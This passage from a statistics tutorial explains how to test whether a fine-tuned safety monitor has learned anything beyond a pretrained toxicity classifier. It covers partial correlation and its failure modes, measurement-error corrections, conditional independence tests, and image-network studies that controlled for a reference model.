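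With this many variables, the formula for three correlations is no longer enough. Epskamp and Fried describe a general method: put all the correlations in a table, or matrix, and compute its inverse, $K$. The partial correlation between variables $i$ and $j$, controlling for all the others, is $-K_{ij}/\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}$. For C, P and Y in the running example, in that order, the inverse is

$$K \approx \begin{pmatrix} 3.26 & -2.17 & -0.87 \\ -2.17 & 2.78 & -0.09 \\ -0.87 & -0.09 & 1.57 \end{pmatrix}.$$

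The entry for C and Y is −0.87, and 0.87 divided by the square root of 3.26 × 1.57 is 0.385, as before. The same calculation gives partial correlations of 0.72 for C and P and 0.04 for P and Y.

### How much the component adds to the prediction

A partial correlation is hard to translate into practical benefit. A developer may find it easier to ask how much better the ratings can be predicted from C and P together than from P alone. This gain is the incremental prediction. The usual measure is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the ratings that a linear regression accounts for. With P alone it is 0.50², or 0.25. With both scores it is

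$$R^2 = \frac{r(P,Y)^2 + r(C,Y)^2 - 2\,r(P,Y)\,r(C,Y)\,r(C,P)}{1 - r(C,P)^2} = \frac{0.25 + 0.36 - 0.48}{0.36} \approx 0.36.$$

Adding C therefore raises $R^2$ by 0.11. This gain equals the squared partial correlation times the share of the variance that P leaves unexplained (0.148 × 0.75), so it is zero exactly when the partial correlation is zero. For the noisy copy, $R^2$ stays at 0.25.

The partial correlation and the gain in $R^2$ differ when P is already very accurate. Suppose P correlates with the ratings at 0.95 and C's partial correlation is still 0.385. P leaves less than 10% of the variance unexplained, so C can add only about 0.014 to $R^2$. The partial correlation is better for testing whether C has learned something P lacks, and the gain in $R^2$ for judging whether the improvement is worth having.

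In *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions* (2020), Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues use this kind of comparison to divide a model's performance into a part that confounders explain and a part independent of them. They work on brain imaging, where researchers usually try to remove a confounder before training by using regression to subtract the part of each input variable that the confounder predicts. Dinga and colleagues show that this is not enough, because a model can still learn information about the confounder that regression can't remove from the inputs.

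Suppose an input variable has the same average for toxic and harmless messages but varies much more among toxic ones. A linear regression of this variable on toxicity has a slope of zero, so subtracting the fitted effect leaves the difference in spread unchanged. A neural network can still detect toxicity by responding to values far from the average in either direction. In Spisak's autism data, subtracting the effect of head motion from the inputs did not remove the bias and even reversed its direction.

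Dinga and colleagues instead control for confounders afterwards, in the model's predictions. In real and simulated data, this worked even where adjusting the inputs had produced false positives. It also suits the test of C because the developer can test the monitor as it stands, without retraining it on altered messages.

In the running example, C alone accounts for 0.36 of the variance in the ratings. Of this, 0.11 is independent of P and 0.25 overlaps with what P explains, so about 31% of C's performance is new. The size of the overlap is only weak evidence that C copied the other 69% from P, because the reference model R described above has almost as much overlap (0.24) even though it did not start from P.

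### When the target is yes or no

Many safety datasets only record whether a message is dangerous. Logistic regression is the usual method for such targets. It predicts the probability $\pi$ that a message is dangerous by fitting a straight line to its logit. The developer fits one regression with P's score and another with both scores:

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = a + b\,p \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = a' + b'p + d\,c.$$

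The developer compares them with a likelihood-ratio test, which uses each regression's deviance $D$. This is −2 times the sum, over all messages, of the logarithm of the probability that the regression gave to the correct label. A lower deviance means a better fit. If C adds nothing and the first equation is correct, the drop in deviance from adding C follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

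Suppose 200 of the 1,000 messages are dangerous. A regression that gives every message the same 20% probability has a deviance of about 1,001. Suppose adding P lowers it to 870, and adding C as well lowers it to 790. The second drop, 80, is far above 3.84, so C contains information about danger that P's score does not, provided the first equation describes P's relationship to danger correctly. Dividing each model's total reduction from 1,001 by 1,001 gives a "pseudo-$R^2$" of 0.13 for P alone and 0.21 for both scores.

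Priya, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Radiomics side experiments and DAFIT approach in identifying pulmonary hypertension*, did this kind of analysis on models that detect high blood pressure in the lungs from heart scans. The 42 patients were older and heavier on average than the 40 healthy controls, so a model could have succeeded partly by recognising age or weight. For each possible confounder, they fitted one logistic regression with the confounder alone, one with the model's prediction alone and one with both.

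Of the confounders Priya and colleagues tested, age explained the most of the diagnoses, but the models' predictions explained a large part of what age did not. To get p-values, they shuffled the diagnoses 100 times and recalculated the likelihood-ratio statistic each time. They did this instead of using the chi-squared distribution because their test sets came from repeatedly splitting the same 82 people and so were not independent. Every combination of model and confounder gave a p-value of 0.0099, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles.

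That is good evidence that no single confounder explained the models' success. But Priya and colleagues controlled for one confounder at a time, to avoid overfitting on so few people, and age, weight and high blood pressure together might explain more than any of them alone. Controlling for a single old output has the same weakness if the developer fine-tuned C from a network with several. Perspective API, for instance, scores comments for insults and threats as well as toxicity. If C's apparently new information is the old threat score, controlling for toxicity alone will make copying look like learning. The developer should include all the old outputs in the regression.

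### The same test in economic forecasting

Economists face a similar problem when they have two forecasts of, say, inflation and want to know whether the less accurate one is still useful. One forecast encompasses another if the second adds no useful information to the first. In these terms, C copies P if P encompasses C.

The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* describes two versions of the test. Fair and Shiller's version regresses the actual outcome on both forecasts, as in incremental prediction, and checks whether each coefficient differs from zero. Chong and Hendry's version, from *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models* (1986), checks whether one forecast can predict the other's errors.

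The Economics Network illustrates both tests with 112 quarters of artificial data, in which one forecast has a mean squared error of 8.81 and the other 0.17. In the Fair–Shiller regression, the better forecast has a coefficient of 0.85, while the worse one has a coefficient of 0.01, which does not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.35). The better forecast also predicts the worse one's errors (p = 0.001), but the worse one does not significantly predict the better one's (p = 0.45). The better forecast therefore encompasses the worse one. Comparing mean squared errors could not have established this, because a much less accurate forecast can still contain information that the other lacks.

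The Chong–Hendry version needs adjusting for C and P because it subtracts the forecast from the outcome. That works for two inflation figures in per cent, but a toxicity score is not a forecast of a danger rating, and the difference between them would mostly reflect their scales. The developer should first use a regression to predict the rating from P's score, and then check whether C predicts the regression's errors. In the running example, the covariance between C and those errors is 0.60 − 0.80 × 0.50, or 0.20, which is also the numerator of the partial correlation.

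In the Fair–Shiller version, with all variables rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the coefficients are 0.56 for C and 0.06 for P. The coefficient for P does not differ significantly from zero, so C comes close to encompassing P, and a developer who has C could probably stop running P. For the noisy copy, the coefficients are 0 for C and 0.50 for P, so the developer would do better to keep P and discard C.

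## When partial correlation gives the wrong answer

In the running example, the monitor C and the danger ratings Y have a partial correlation of 0.385, controlling for the toxicity classifier P. A developer will usually want to conclude more from this, for instance that C has learned to recognise something other than toxicity. Constructed cases, where we know the truth in advance, show when that conclusion is wrong and when C has learned something new despite a partial correlation of zero.

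### Two noisy readings of one trait

Suppose C and P both measure toxicity and nothing else. Each has a reliability of 0.8, which means that toxicity accounts for 80% of the variance in its scores, and random errors, unrelated between the two models, account for the rest. C could be little more than P retrained with a new seed. If toxicity itself correlates with the ratings at 0.6, then r(C,P) is 0.80, and C and P each correlate with the ratings at √0.8 × 0.6, or 0.537. The partial correlation is

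$$r(C,Y \mid P) = \frac{0.537 - 0.80 \times 0.537}{\sqrt{(1-0.80^2)(1-0.537^2)}} \approx 0.21.$$

With 1,000 messages, the 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.27. The result is highly significant, although C has learned no new trait.

The partial correlation correctly shows that C's score adds information to P's score. C and P make different errors, so their average measures toxicity better than either does alone, and adding C to P raises $R^2$ from 0.29 to 0.32. The developer knows P's score exactly, so the control contains no error if the claim is about that score. The error matters when the claim is about toxicity, which P's score measures imperfectly.

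The running example has the same weakness. If C measured toxicity with a reliability of 0.96 and P with a reliability of 0.67, and toxicity correlated with the ratings at 0.61, the three correlations would still be 0.80, 0.50 and 0.60. So the monitor may have learned to recognise requests for instructions, or fine-tuning may only have made it a more reliable toxicity classifier.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows how often controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder produces false positives. In one of its simulations, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation between sales and deaths. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4, left a spurious partial correlation in 92% of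 10,000 simulated data sets of 120 days each.

More data makes this worse, because the error in the control remains while the power to detect its effects grows. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that, at a reliability of 0.8, the false-positive rate is 9% for 300 people and underlying correlations of 0.4. For 30,000 people it is 25%, even with correlations of only 0.2. They also consider two measures of a single trait, like C and P above. If both have a reliability of 0.8 and the trait correlates with the outcome at 0.5, then with 300 people both measures appear to contribute separately more than 65% of the time.

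### Curves and interactions

Let P give each message a score of −1, 0 or 1, equally often, and let C and Y both equal P². C is then a pure copy, because P's score determines it completely. C is high at both ends of P's scale and low in the middle, so r(C,P) is 0, and so is r(P,Y). Subtracting the best straight-line fit on P from C and Y therefore removes none of their variation. Since C and Y are identical, their partial correlation is 1, which would wrongly be read as the strongest possible evidence of learning. The all-or-nothing copy, whose partial correlation is 0.41, is a milder example of the same failure.

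In real data, a partial correlation can depend heavily on how the control variable is modelled. Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, fine-tuned image networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers and counted abrupt changes in how well each network separated the classes during training. On a benchmark with 100 classes, this count had a correlation of −0.87 with final accuracy over 15 training runs. Controlling for the number of layers as a linear effect left a partial correlation of −0.69 (p = 0.007), but treating the three architectures as separate categories left only −0.26 (p = 0.35). The average count was 0.8 for the smallest network and 7.8 for both of the others, so it did not change linearly with the number of layers. With so few runs, though, the 95% interval around −0.26 is roughly −0.7 to 0.3, so the count may still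 give some information about accuracy beyond what the architecture gives.

Partial correlation can also miss learning altogether. Suppose the pretrained classifier's score P and the rating Y are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the trained model's score C is P times Y. C is then 1 when P matches the rating and −1 when it doesn't, so the model has learned when the classifier is wrong. A developer who has both scores can multiply them to get every rating exactly. But all three pairwise correlations are zero, so the partial correlation is zero too.

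The partial correlation is zero because it averages over all the messages. C and Y correlate at 1 where P is 1 and at −1 where P is −1. A developer can detect this by calculating the correlation separately for messages with high and low values of P, or by adding the product of C and P to the regression.

### Labels made with the classifier's help

Suppose the developer shows the raters P's verdict next to each message, and P marks the upper half of its scores as toxic. The raters accept the verdict without thinking for 60% of the messages and judge the other 40% correctly. Assume that half the messages are dangerous and that danger is unrelated to toxicity. A component that only repeats P's verdict agrees with 80% of the labels, while a perfect danger monitor agrees with 70%. Training C on these labels therefore pushes it towards copying P, and a test that uses the same labels scores copying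 higher than detecting danger.

Partial correlation barely distinguishes the component that repeats P's verdict (0.41) from the perfect monitor (0.46). With labels from raters who had not seen the verdict, the two values would be 0 and 1.

The copy passes the test because P's verdict jumps at the midpoint of its score, so a straight line can't remove the verdict's influence on the labels. If the raters had instead moved each rating up or down in proportion to P's score, subtracting the line would have removed the shift completely. A more flexible regression can fit the jump, but it can't remove the influence of another classifier, such as an old version of P whose scores the developer no longer has. The surest remedy, and probably the most expensive, is to collect new labels from raters who see no model's output.

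### Choosing test messages by their scores

Because human ratings cost money, developers often collect them for only some messages. If they choose those messages using only P's score, and the relationships are linear with even scatter, the partial correlation stays the same. Otherwise it can change a lot. In the example where C is P times Y, rating only the messages with P = 1 turns a partial correlation of 0 into a plain correlation of 1.

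Using C's scores to choose which messages to rate tends to hide learning. Suppose the developer rates only the 20% of messages that C scores highest. If the scores and ratings are jointly normal, the running example's partial correlation falls from 0.385 to about 0.27, because C's scores vary less among those messages. The noisy copy's partial correlation stays at zero.

Selecting test messages by both C's score and the actual danger is worse, because it can create a correlation where there was none. Among messages with the same P score, suppose that C flags half at random and that half are dangerous. The developer tests on a log of messages that C flagged or that users correctly reported as dangerous. The log therefore omits the quarter of messages that are neither flagged nor dangerous. Among the rest, C's flags and danger correlate at −0.5, because an unflagged message can be in the log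 only if it is dangerous. Epskamp and Fried warn more generally that conditioning on a common effect of two variables can create a partial correlation between them.

### Allowing for measurement error

For claims about toxicity itself, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the trait as an unobserved variable and each score as the trait plus error. With one control, the simplest version divides P's squared correlations, and the product of its two correlations, by its reliability $\rho$:

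$$r(C,Y \mid \text{toxicity}) = \frac{r(C,Y) - r(C,P)\,r(P,Y)/\rho}{\sqrt{\left(1 - r(C,P)^2/\rho\right)\left(1 - r(P,Y)^2/\rho\right)}}.$$

This gives zero, as it should, for two noisy readings of one trait with a reliability of 0.8. In the running example, it gives 0.385 if P measures toxicity perfectly, 0.31 if P's reliability is 0.85, and zero if that reliability is 0.67. When researchers can't estimate the reliability, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis over a range of values to see where the conclusion changes.

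The developer can estimate P's reliability by correlating it with a second version trained from a new seed. That estimate is too high if both versions share errors from their training data. C probably also shares some of P's particular errors, because it started from P. The formula then counts too much of C's score as toxicity, which is an error in the opposite direction. Reporting a range of values is therefore more honest than reporting a single corrected figure.

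Westfall and Yarkoni reanalysed data from 604 people who filled in two personality questionnaires. Three traits, including extraversion, are supposed to mean the same thing in both. In ordinary regressions, the two questionnaires' versions of each trait often seemed to predict people's behaviour independently, but they almost never did once the model accounted for measurement error.

This correction needs more data. In simulations where the control and the predictor overlapped heavily, it took about 800 people to detect a partial correlation of 0.1 four times out of five when the control was measured without error, and about 1,600 when its reliability was 0.8. With a reliability of 0.4, it seemed to take tens of thousands.

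### Several controls at once

Another way to reduce the error is to control for several toxicity classifiers. In the example with two noisy readings, adding a second classifier of the same reliability lowers the partial correlation from 0.21 to 0.13, and using five lowers it to 0.06. At n = 1,000, even 0.06 is barely significant. These figures assume that the classifiers' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic because the mistakes of separately built models tend to correlate strongly.

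Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, argue that adding control variables can hurt a predictive model, contrary to common belief, and that researchers should measure the effect of each set of controls on their own data. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* similarly warns that controlling for a variable just because it correlates with the effect of interest can introduce bias.

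A record of whether moderators removed each message would be a bad control in the test of C if the moderators acted on both C's score and their own judgement of danger. Controlling for it would create the same kind of false relationship as controlling for the log of flagged and reported messages. Controlling for a reference model R that learned to detect danger is legitimate but tests something different. If C and R have both learned to recognise requests for instructions, controlling for R removes much of the effect of what C has learned, so a low partial correlation means only that C has learned little that R hasn't.

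### Flexible regression before taking residuals

The obvious remedy for curves is to replace the straight line with a regression that can bend. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, describe a test based on this idea:

1. Predict C from P with any suitable regression method, giving $\hat f(p_i)$ for message $i$.
2. Predict Y from P in the same way, giving $\hat g(p_i)$.
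3. Multiply the two residuals for each message: $m_i = (c_i - \hat f(p_i))(y_i - \hat g(p_i))$.
4. Divide the average product $\bar m$ by its standard error, $s_m/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_m$ is the standard deviation of the products.

If C adds nothing to P, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. The main requirement is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$. Neither regression has to be especially accurate, because the bias depends on the product of their errors.

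When C and Y both equal P², a regression that gives each of P's three values its own average predicts both perfectly, leaving no residuals to suggest learning. For continuous scores, a common choice is a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. Splines follow gentle bends well but round off sudden jumps. With the all-or-nothing copy, a spline would leave matching residuals in C and Y near P's midpoint, which would look like learning. A decision tree suits that case better because it splits P's scale into steps.

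The test also handles uneven scatter. Suppose C and Y are unrelated at any given P score, but both vary more the further that score is from average. In Shah and Peters's example, each is P multiplied by its own independent noise. The usual standard error for a partial correlation is then too small by a factor of √3, and a test meant to give 5% false positives gives about 26% in large samples. The test corrects this by dividing by the spread of the products $m_i$.

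The drawback is that the developer has to choose the regression. One that is too rigid leaves part of P's influence in both residuals, where it can be mistaken for learning, while one that is too flexible fits noise. No regression helps when C is P times Y, because the products of the residuals still average zero. Shah and Peters suggest also testing transformed versions of the variables, chosen without looking at the data. In this case, replacing C with C times P would reveal the relationship.

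Taking residuals can itself cause problems if the developer then trains another model on them. *Confound-leakage* warns that regressing a confounder out of a model's inputs can leak information about the target into those inputs. One sign of this is that the model performs better after the removal than before. The developer can also shuffle the inputs before removing the confounder. If the model still predicts well, the information probably came from the removal.

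### Partial distance correlation

Partial distance correlation works with the distances between messages' scores instead of the scores themselves. Székely and Rizzo (2014), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, start with a table of the differences $a_{ij} = |c_i - c_j|$ between every pair of messages. They then centre it, setting the diagonal to zero and every other entry to

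$$\tilde A_{ij} = a_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} a_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} a_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l} a_{kl}.$$

The same steps produce a table for Y and one for P. The correlation between the entries of C's table and those of Y's table estimates the squared distance correlation. Its population value is zero only if C and Y are independent, so it can detect curved relationships that Pearson's correlation misses. For the partial version, the developer finds the multiple of P's table that best fits C's table and subtracts it, does the same for Y's table, and correlates what is left. The formula is the same as for ordinary partial correlation, with these table correlations in place of the three $r$ values.

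If the scores and ratings in the running example are jointly normal, the partial distance correlation is 0.23 for the monitor that learned something and 0.016 for the noisy copy, even though the copy's score adds nothing to P's. Székely and Rizzo warn that a partial distance correlation of zero is not equivalent to conditional independence. They construct three normal variables with a partial distance correlation of exactly zero and an ordinary partial correlation of −0.025, so the first two are not conditionally independent given the third.

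These discrepancies are small, but partial distance correlation can also fail as badly as ordinary partial correlation:

| Case | Truth | Partial correlation | Partial distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and P are noisy readings of one trait | No new trait | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| C = Y = P² | Pure copy | 1 | 1 |
| C = P × Y | New information | 0 | 0 |

The 0.13 assumes joint normality. When C and Y both equal P², their tables are identical, and subtracting the same multiple of P's table from both leaves them identical. When C is P times Y, every pair of variables is independent, so all three distance correlations are zero.

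The method is more useful for finding curved relationships that a linear analysis overlooks. Székely and Rizzo used it to choose predictors of a blood marker in prostate cancer data. It ranked a measure of tumour aggressiveness, which has a strongly curved relationship with the marker, fourth of eight, whereas ordinary stepwise regression ranked it last. The method also allows each variable to have many dimensions, so the developer can control for all of P's outputs together, or for P's internal representation.

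### Conditional permutation tests

Permutation tests usually work by shuffling one variable many times and checking whether the real data give a stronger result than the shuffled data. Ordinary shuffling doesn't work as a test for copying. If the developer shuffles the ratings, their correlation with C falls to about zero, so even the noisy copy's 0.40 looks highly significant. But shuffling also removes the correlation between the ratings and P, which is the only reason the noisy copy correlates with the ratings.

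A conditional permutation test makes some rearrangements more likely than others, so that the shuffled ratings keep their relationship to P and lose any further relationship to C. In the running example, the shuffled ratings would correlate with C at around 0.40. The noisy copy's real correlation of 0.40 is typical of the shuffles, while 0.60 for the monitor that learned something is unusually high. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose correlation with C is at least as strong as the real one.

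Spisak's partial confounder test uses this method to check whether C and P are independent given Y. It models how P depends on Y with a generalised additive model, a regression built from smooth curves, and uses that model to rearrange P's scores. The test statistic is the $R^2$ between C and P. Spisak's full confounder test, which addresses copying, needs a model of how Y depends on P. Neither test assumes anything about the distribution of C's scores, which helps because neural networks often produce scores that are far from normally distributed. In Spisak's simulations, by contrast, partial Spearman rank correlation failed even with fairly small departures from normality and linearity.

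*Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* applies both tests to models that use brain scans to predict how well people sleep. The two p-values are easy to misread because a low one counts against such a model in the partial test but in its favour in the full test. As with a partial correlation near zero, a high p-value in the full test may only mean that the sample is too small.

If the model of Y given P is accurate, the full test handles curved relationships correctly. When C and Y both equal P², the only permissible rearrangements swap ratings among messages with the same value of P². This leaves every rating unchanged, so the p-value is 1. With $R^2$ as the statistic, the test would still miss a C that equals P times Y. But conditional permutation works with any statistic chosen in advance, and the correlation between C times P and Y would detect this relationship. The full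 test requires more computation and, again, depends on an accurate model, because a poor model of Y given P produces shuffled ratings with the wrong relationship to P.

### Why every test needs assumptions

Shah and Peters prove that no test can avoid such dependence when the control is continuous. If a test wrongly reports learning at most 5% of the time, whatever the true relationship between P and the other variables, it also detects real learning at most 5% of the time. This holds however much C has learned and however many messages the developer has, so the test is no better than reporting learning at random 5% of the time.

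The proof relies on a continuous score being able to hold extra information in its later decimals. Suppose P scores a message 0.62 and C scores it 0.85. An alternative classifier could score it 0.62000085. Its scores would be practically equal to P's, but they would determine C's exactly, so C would be a copy of it. However many messages the developer has, someone could place C's scores so far down the decimals that the test gives the same result for P and for the alternative. So a test that never reports learning when C is a copy can't detect learning when it has happened.

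No one expects a toxicity classifier to work like that, and assumptions that rule it out make testing possible. For example, a developer might assume that the average rating changes smoothly with P's score. The smoother the relationship, the fewer messages the test needs. Shah and Peters illustrate this with increasingly wavy relationships between the control and the other two variables. For samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, they found a relationship wavy enough to push the false-positive rate of their own test above 5%.

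The theorem has exceptions. If P takes only a few values, the developer can test whether C and Y are related at each value. Testing is also possible if the distribution of C or Y given P is known in advance. Sorting a continuous P score into a few groups does not meet the first exception, because P still varies within each group. For example, if the developer controls only for whether P's score is above or below average, the noisy copy gets a partial correlation of 0.21, as though it had learned something.

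The developer should choose a test whose assumptions are easy to check. Shah and Peters prefer tests based on regression because they turn an obscure question about conditional independence into a familiar one about how well P predicts C and Y. The developer can also check whether a test gives false positives by swapping C's scores among messages that P scores almost identically. This creates an artificial component that has C's relationship to P but no further information about danger. If the test reports learning for many more than 5% of such components, the developer shouldn't trust its result for C. This check assumes that the distributions of C and Y barely change between messages with nearly the same P score.

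## Studies that controlled for a reference model in image tasks

Four studies of image networks, published between 2022 and 2026, show how partial correlation behaves on real models. None involves a component C fine-tuned from the classifier P, but each has close counterparts to at least three of C, P, Y and R. The studies differ mainly in what the researchers controlled for, which determines what we can conclude from their results.

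### Networks that recognise sex instead of hair colour

A network trained to pick out blond people may learn to pick out women instead, if nearly all the blond people in its training pictures are women. Researchers call this a shortcut: a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, describe a test for shortcuts called OSCAR, which compares three networks:

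- The test model, C, learns the task from data that may contain the shortcut.
- The attribute model, P, learns to predict the person's sex.
- The baseline model, R, learns the same task as C, but from data in which sex is roughly balanced across the labels.

All three start from the same kind of general-purpose image network. C does not start from P, so any special resemblance between C and P comes from C's training data and not from inherited weights.

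In the main experiments, the shortcut gave the right label for almost every training image. Of the 10,000 face photographs used to train C, only 25 showed blond men and 25 showed women who weren't blond, so sex alone gave the right label for 99.5%. Achara and colleagues built a matching set of chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. They also used brain scans, where the task was to detect Alzheimer's disease and 29 of C's 1,347 training scans were exceptions to the shortcut.

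OSCAR does not correlate the networks' output scores. It correlates rankings of image regions:

1. For each test image and each network, make a heat map of how strongly each part of the image affects the output. Achara and colleagues mostly used Grad-CAM, a method that works this out from the network's gradients.
2. Divide the image into regions, average the heat map within each region, and rank the regions from most to least important.
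3. Take each region's median rank over all the test images. This gives one profile per network.
4. Predict C's and P's profiles from R's with a straight line, and correlate the residuals across the regions.

The result is r(C,P | R), calculated over regions instead of messages. A high value means that C and P rely on the same parts of the image more than expected from R's profile. Their scores can still differ, because two networks can both rely on the chin but use it differently in scoring.

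| Images | Task for C | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Blond hair | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Brain scans | Alzheimer's disease | 0.89 | not tested |

The columns are two network designs, and the ranges cover four ways of dividing the images. To test for significance, Achara and colleagues shuffled the regions 10,000 times. The resulting p-values are probably too small, because neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks. ResNet50's last convolutional stage divides a picture of this size into only 7 by 7 cells, so even 256 regions contain at most 49 independent values. The bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test images, avoid this problem. The partial correlations were also stable when Achara and colleagues retrained the networks with new random seeds.

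### What happened as the training data were balanced

A partial correlation that controls for a single reference model should be compared with a measured baseline rather than with zero. Achara and colleagues measured one by retraining C with more images that broke the pattern, increasing their share of the training set from 10% to 40%. C's accuracy rose on the group it had classified least accurately, while r(C,P | R) fell towards zero on chest X-rays and from strongly positive to negative on faces.

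The plain correlation between C's and P's profiles changed much less, and hardly at all on chest X-rays. Without R, the test would have missed most of the difference between a model that relied on the shortcut and one that didn't.

The negative values on faces are harder to interpret. Achara and colleagues suggest that cues to sex are concentrated in a few parts of the face, and that C departs from P there once the shortcut stops working. C's profile may also have become so similar to R's that only small differences were left to correlate. A correlation between residuals doesn't depend on their size, so it can be strong even when the residuals are too small to matter much.

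The reference model R may also use the shortcut. For faces, its training data were not fully balanced, because only 1,374 pictures of blond men were available, compared with 2,500 in each of the other groups. If R also relies on sex to some extent, controlling for R removes part of the resemblance that the test is meant to detect.

### Resemblance without pure copying

C's accuracy shows that it had learned to respond to something besides sex, presumably hair, despite the partial correlation of 0.96. The test set had equal numbers of men and women within each hair colour, so a network that responded only to sex would average 50% over the two hair colours. The ResNet50 version of C averaged 68%, although it was right for only 21% of its worst group. OSCAR's partial correlation therefore measures how far C relies on the same evidence as P, but not whether C has learned anything more.

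Achara and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the person's sex from each network's second-to-last layer. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen man above a randomly chosen woman. For ResNet50 on faces, the AUC was 0.982 for the most biased model and 0.972 for the balanced baseline. Sex was almost equally easy to predict from both, although only the biased model depended on it heavily. The gap was wider for InceptionV3 on chest X-rays (0.877 against 0.758).

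OSCAR also shows where the resemblance comes from, because a partial correlation splits into one term per region. If $z_{C,j}$ and $z_{P,j}$ are the two residuals for region $j$, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, then over $n$ regions

$$r(C,P \mid R) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{C,j}\,z_{P,j}.$$

For the biased face models, the largest terms came from the lower part of the face. To check that these regions mattered, Achara and colleagues gave less weight to regions where C resembled P and more to regions where it resembled R, without retraining C. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 21% to 75% for ResNet50 and from 17% to 38% for InceptionV3. When they moved the same weights to the wrong places, this accuracy averaged only 21% and 27%. On chest X-rays, the correctly placed weights made little difference (26% to 30%, and 35% to 33%), perhaps because the fluid has no fixed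 location.

The same formula works for messages. In the running example, the polite question about poisoning a reservoir had residuals of 1.2 for C and 2.0 for the human rating. Dividing these by their standard deviations, 0.60 and 0.87, gives 2.0 and 2.3, whose product is 4.6. The average product over all messages is the partial correlation, 0.385, so this message contributes 12 times as much as the average. The developer can sort the messages by this product and read those at the top. If they are polite requests for instructions, C has probably learned to recognise such requests. If they are insults that P misjudged, C may only be a more reliable toxicity classifier.

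### Image generators and human ratings

Achara and colleagues left the target Y out of their partial correlation. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) included the target to test whether image generators carry information that other vision models lack about what looks natural to people.

Many image generators learn by removing noise from pictures, and their loss measures their error. Fukiage added noise to a picture, measured the generator's loss, and averaged it over 20 noise samples at 50 or 100 noise levels. For single pictures, this average predicted human ratings poorly because it depends heavily on the picture's complexity. For example, deleting a shadow lowers the loss even though it makes the scene physically wrong.

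Fukiage therefore used pairs of pictures that differed in one respect. In 280 pairs of faces, the altered version had its eyes and mouth flipped. In 288 pairs of computer-generated scenes, it had swapped shadows, swapped reflections or an object lit from the wrong side. The variables were:

- **Y**, how much less natural people rated the altered version;
- **C**, how much the alteration raised a generator's loss;
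- **P**, how far the alteration moved the picture in the representation of an encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers.

A developer could test the monitor in a similar way, with pairs of equally polite messages of which only one asks for dangerous help.

Nobody had fine-tuned these models to judge naturalness, and the generators did not start from the encoders. The study therefore illustrates the method and provides no direct evidence about whether fine-tuned components copy. Fukiage compared the five best of 25 generators with the five best of 12 encoders:

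| Median | Faces | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| r(C,Y) | 0.816 | 0.602 |
| r(P,Y) | 0.660 | 0.492 |
| r(C,Y \| P) | 0.676 | 0.510 |
| r(P,Y \| C) | 0.130 | 0.375 |

On faces, the encoders predict the ratings fairly well alone but add little to the generators. For example, if a generator and an encoder had the plain correlations in the table and correlated with each other at 0.75, the generator's partial correlation would be 0.65 and the encoder's would be 0.13. On lighting, each kind of model has substantial information that the other lacks. Based on the medians, adding an encoder to a generator would raise $R^2$ by about 0.09 on lighting and by less than 0.01 on faces.

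### Choosing the best models before testing them

Any layer of an encoder could supply P. Fukiage searched 314 intermediate blocks and the final outputs of the 12 encoders, and kept the layer from each encoder that correlated best with the human ratings. This makes P a demanding control, but Fukiage also used the ratings to choose the five best generators, which favours C.

Choosing models and testing them on the same ratings makes the results look more certain than they are. To account for this, Fukiage drew 10,000 bootstrap samples of raters and scenes and repeated the whole choice of layers and models in each. On faces, the 95% intervals were 0.61 to 0.70 for r(C,Y | P) and 0.05 to 0.23 for r(P,Y | C). These intervals allow for the fact that other models might have been chosen with other data, but they don't remove the bias that choosing the best-scoring models adds to the estimates. Removing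 it would take new scenes. For the same reason, a developer who trains several versions of the monitor and keeps the one with the highest partial correlation should recalculate it on new messages.

Part of the agreement between people and generators on faces also comes from the difference between upright and upside-down faces. Flipped eyes and mouths look grotesque in an upright face but are hard to notice in an upside-down one, and both people and generators responded more strongly to the upright faces. When Fukiage subtracted the average for each orientation, the median correlation with the ratings across all 25 generators fell from 0.747 to 0.411. The partial correlations in the table cover both orientations together, so they partly reflect this difference.

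The control is also incomplete because the distance between two pictures in an encoder's representation measures how much a picture changed but not whether it became better or worse. The encoder could hold information about naturalness that this distance doesn't capture. The results show that generators add information beyond this distance, but not that they add information beyond everything the encoder represents.

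### Subtracting one network's features from another's

Partial distance correlation can control for a whole representation. In *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning*, Zhen, Meng and colleagues (2022) applied it to the features just before the final layer of networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For the target, they used the language model BERT to convert the class names into lists of numbers, because ordinary labels don't encode that a cat is more like a dog than like an aeroplane.

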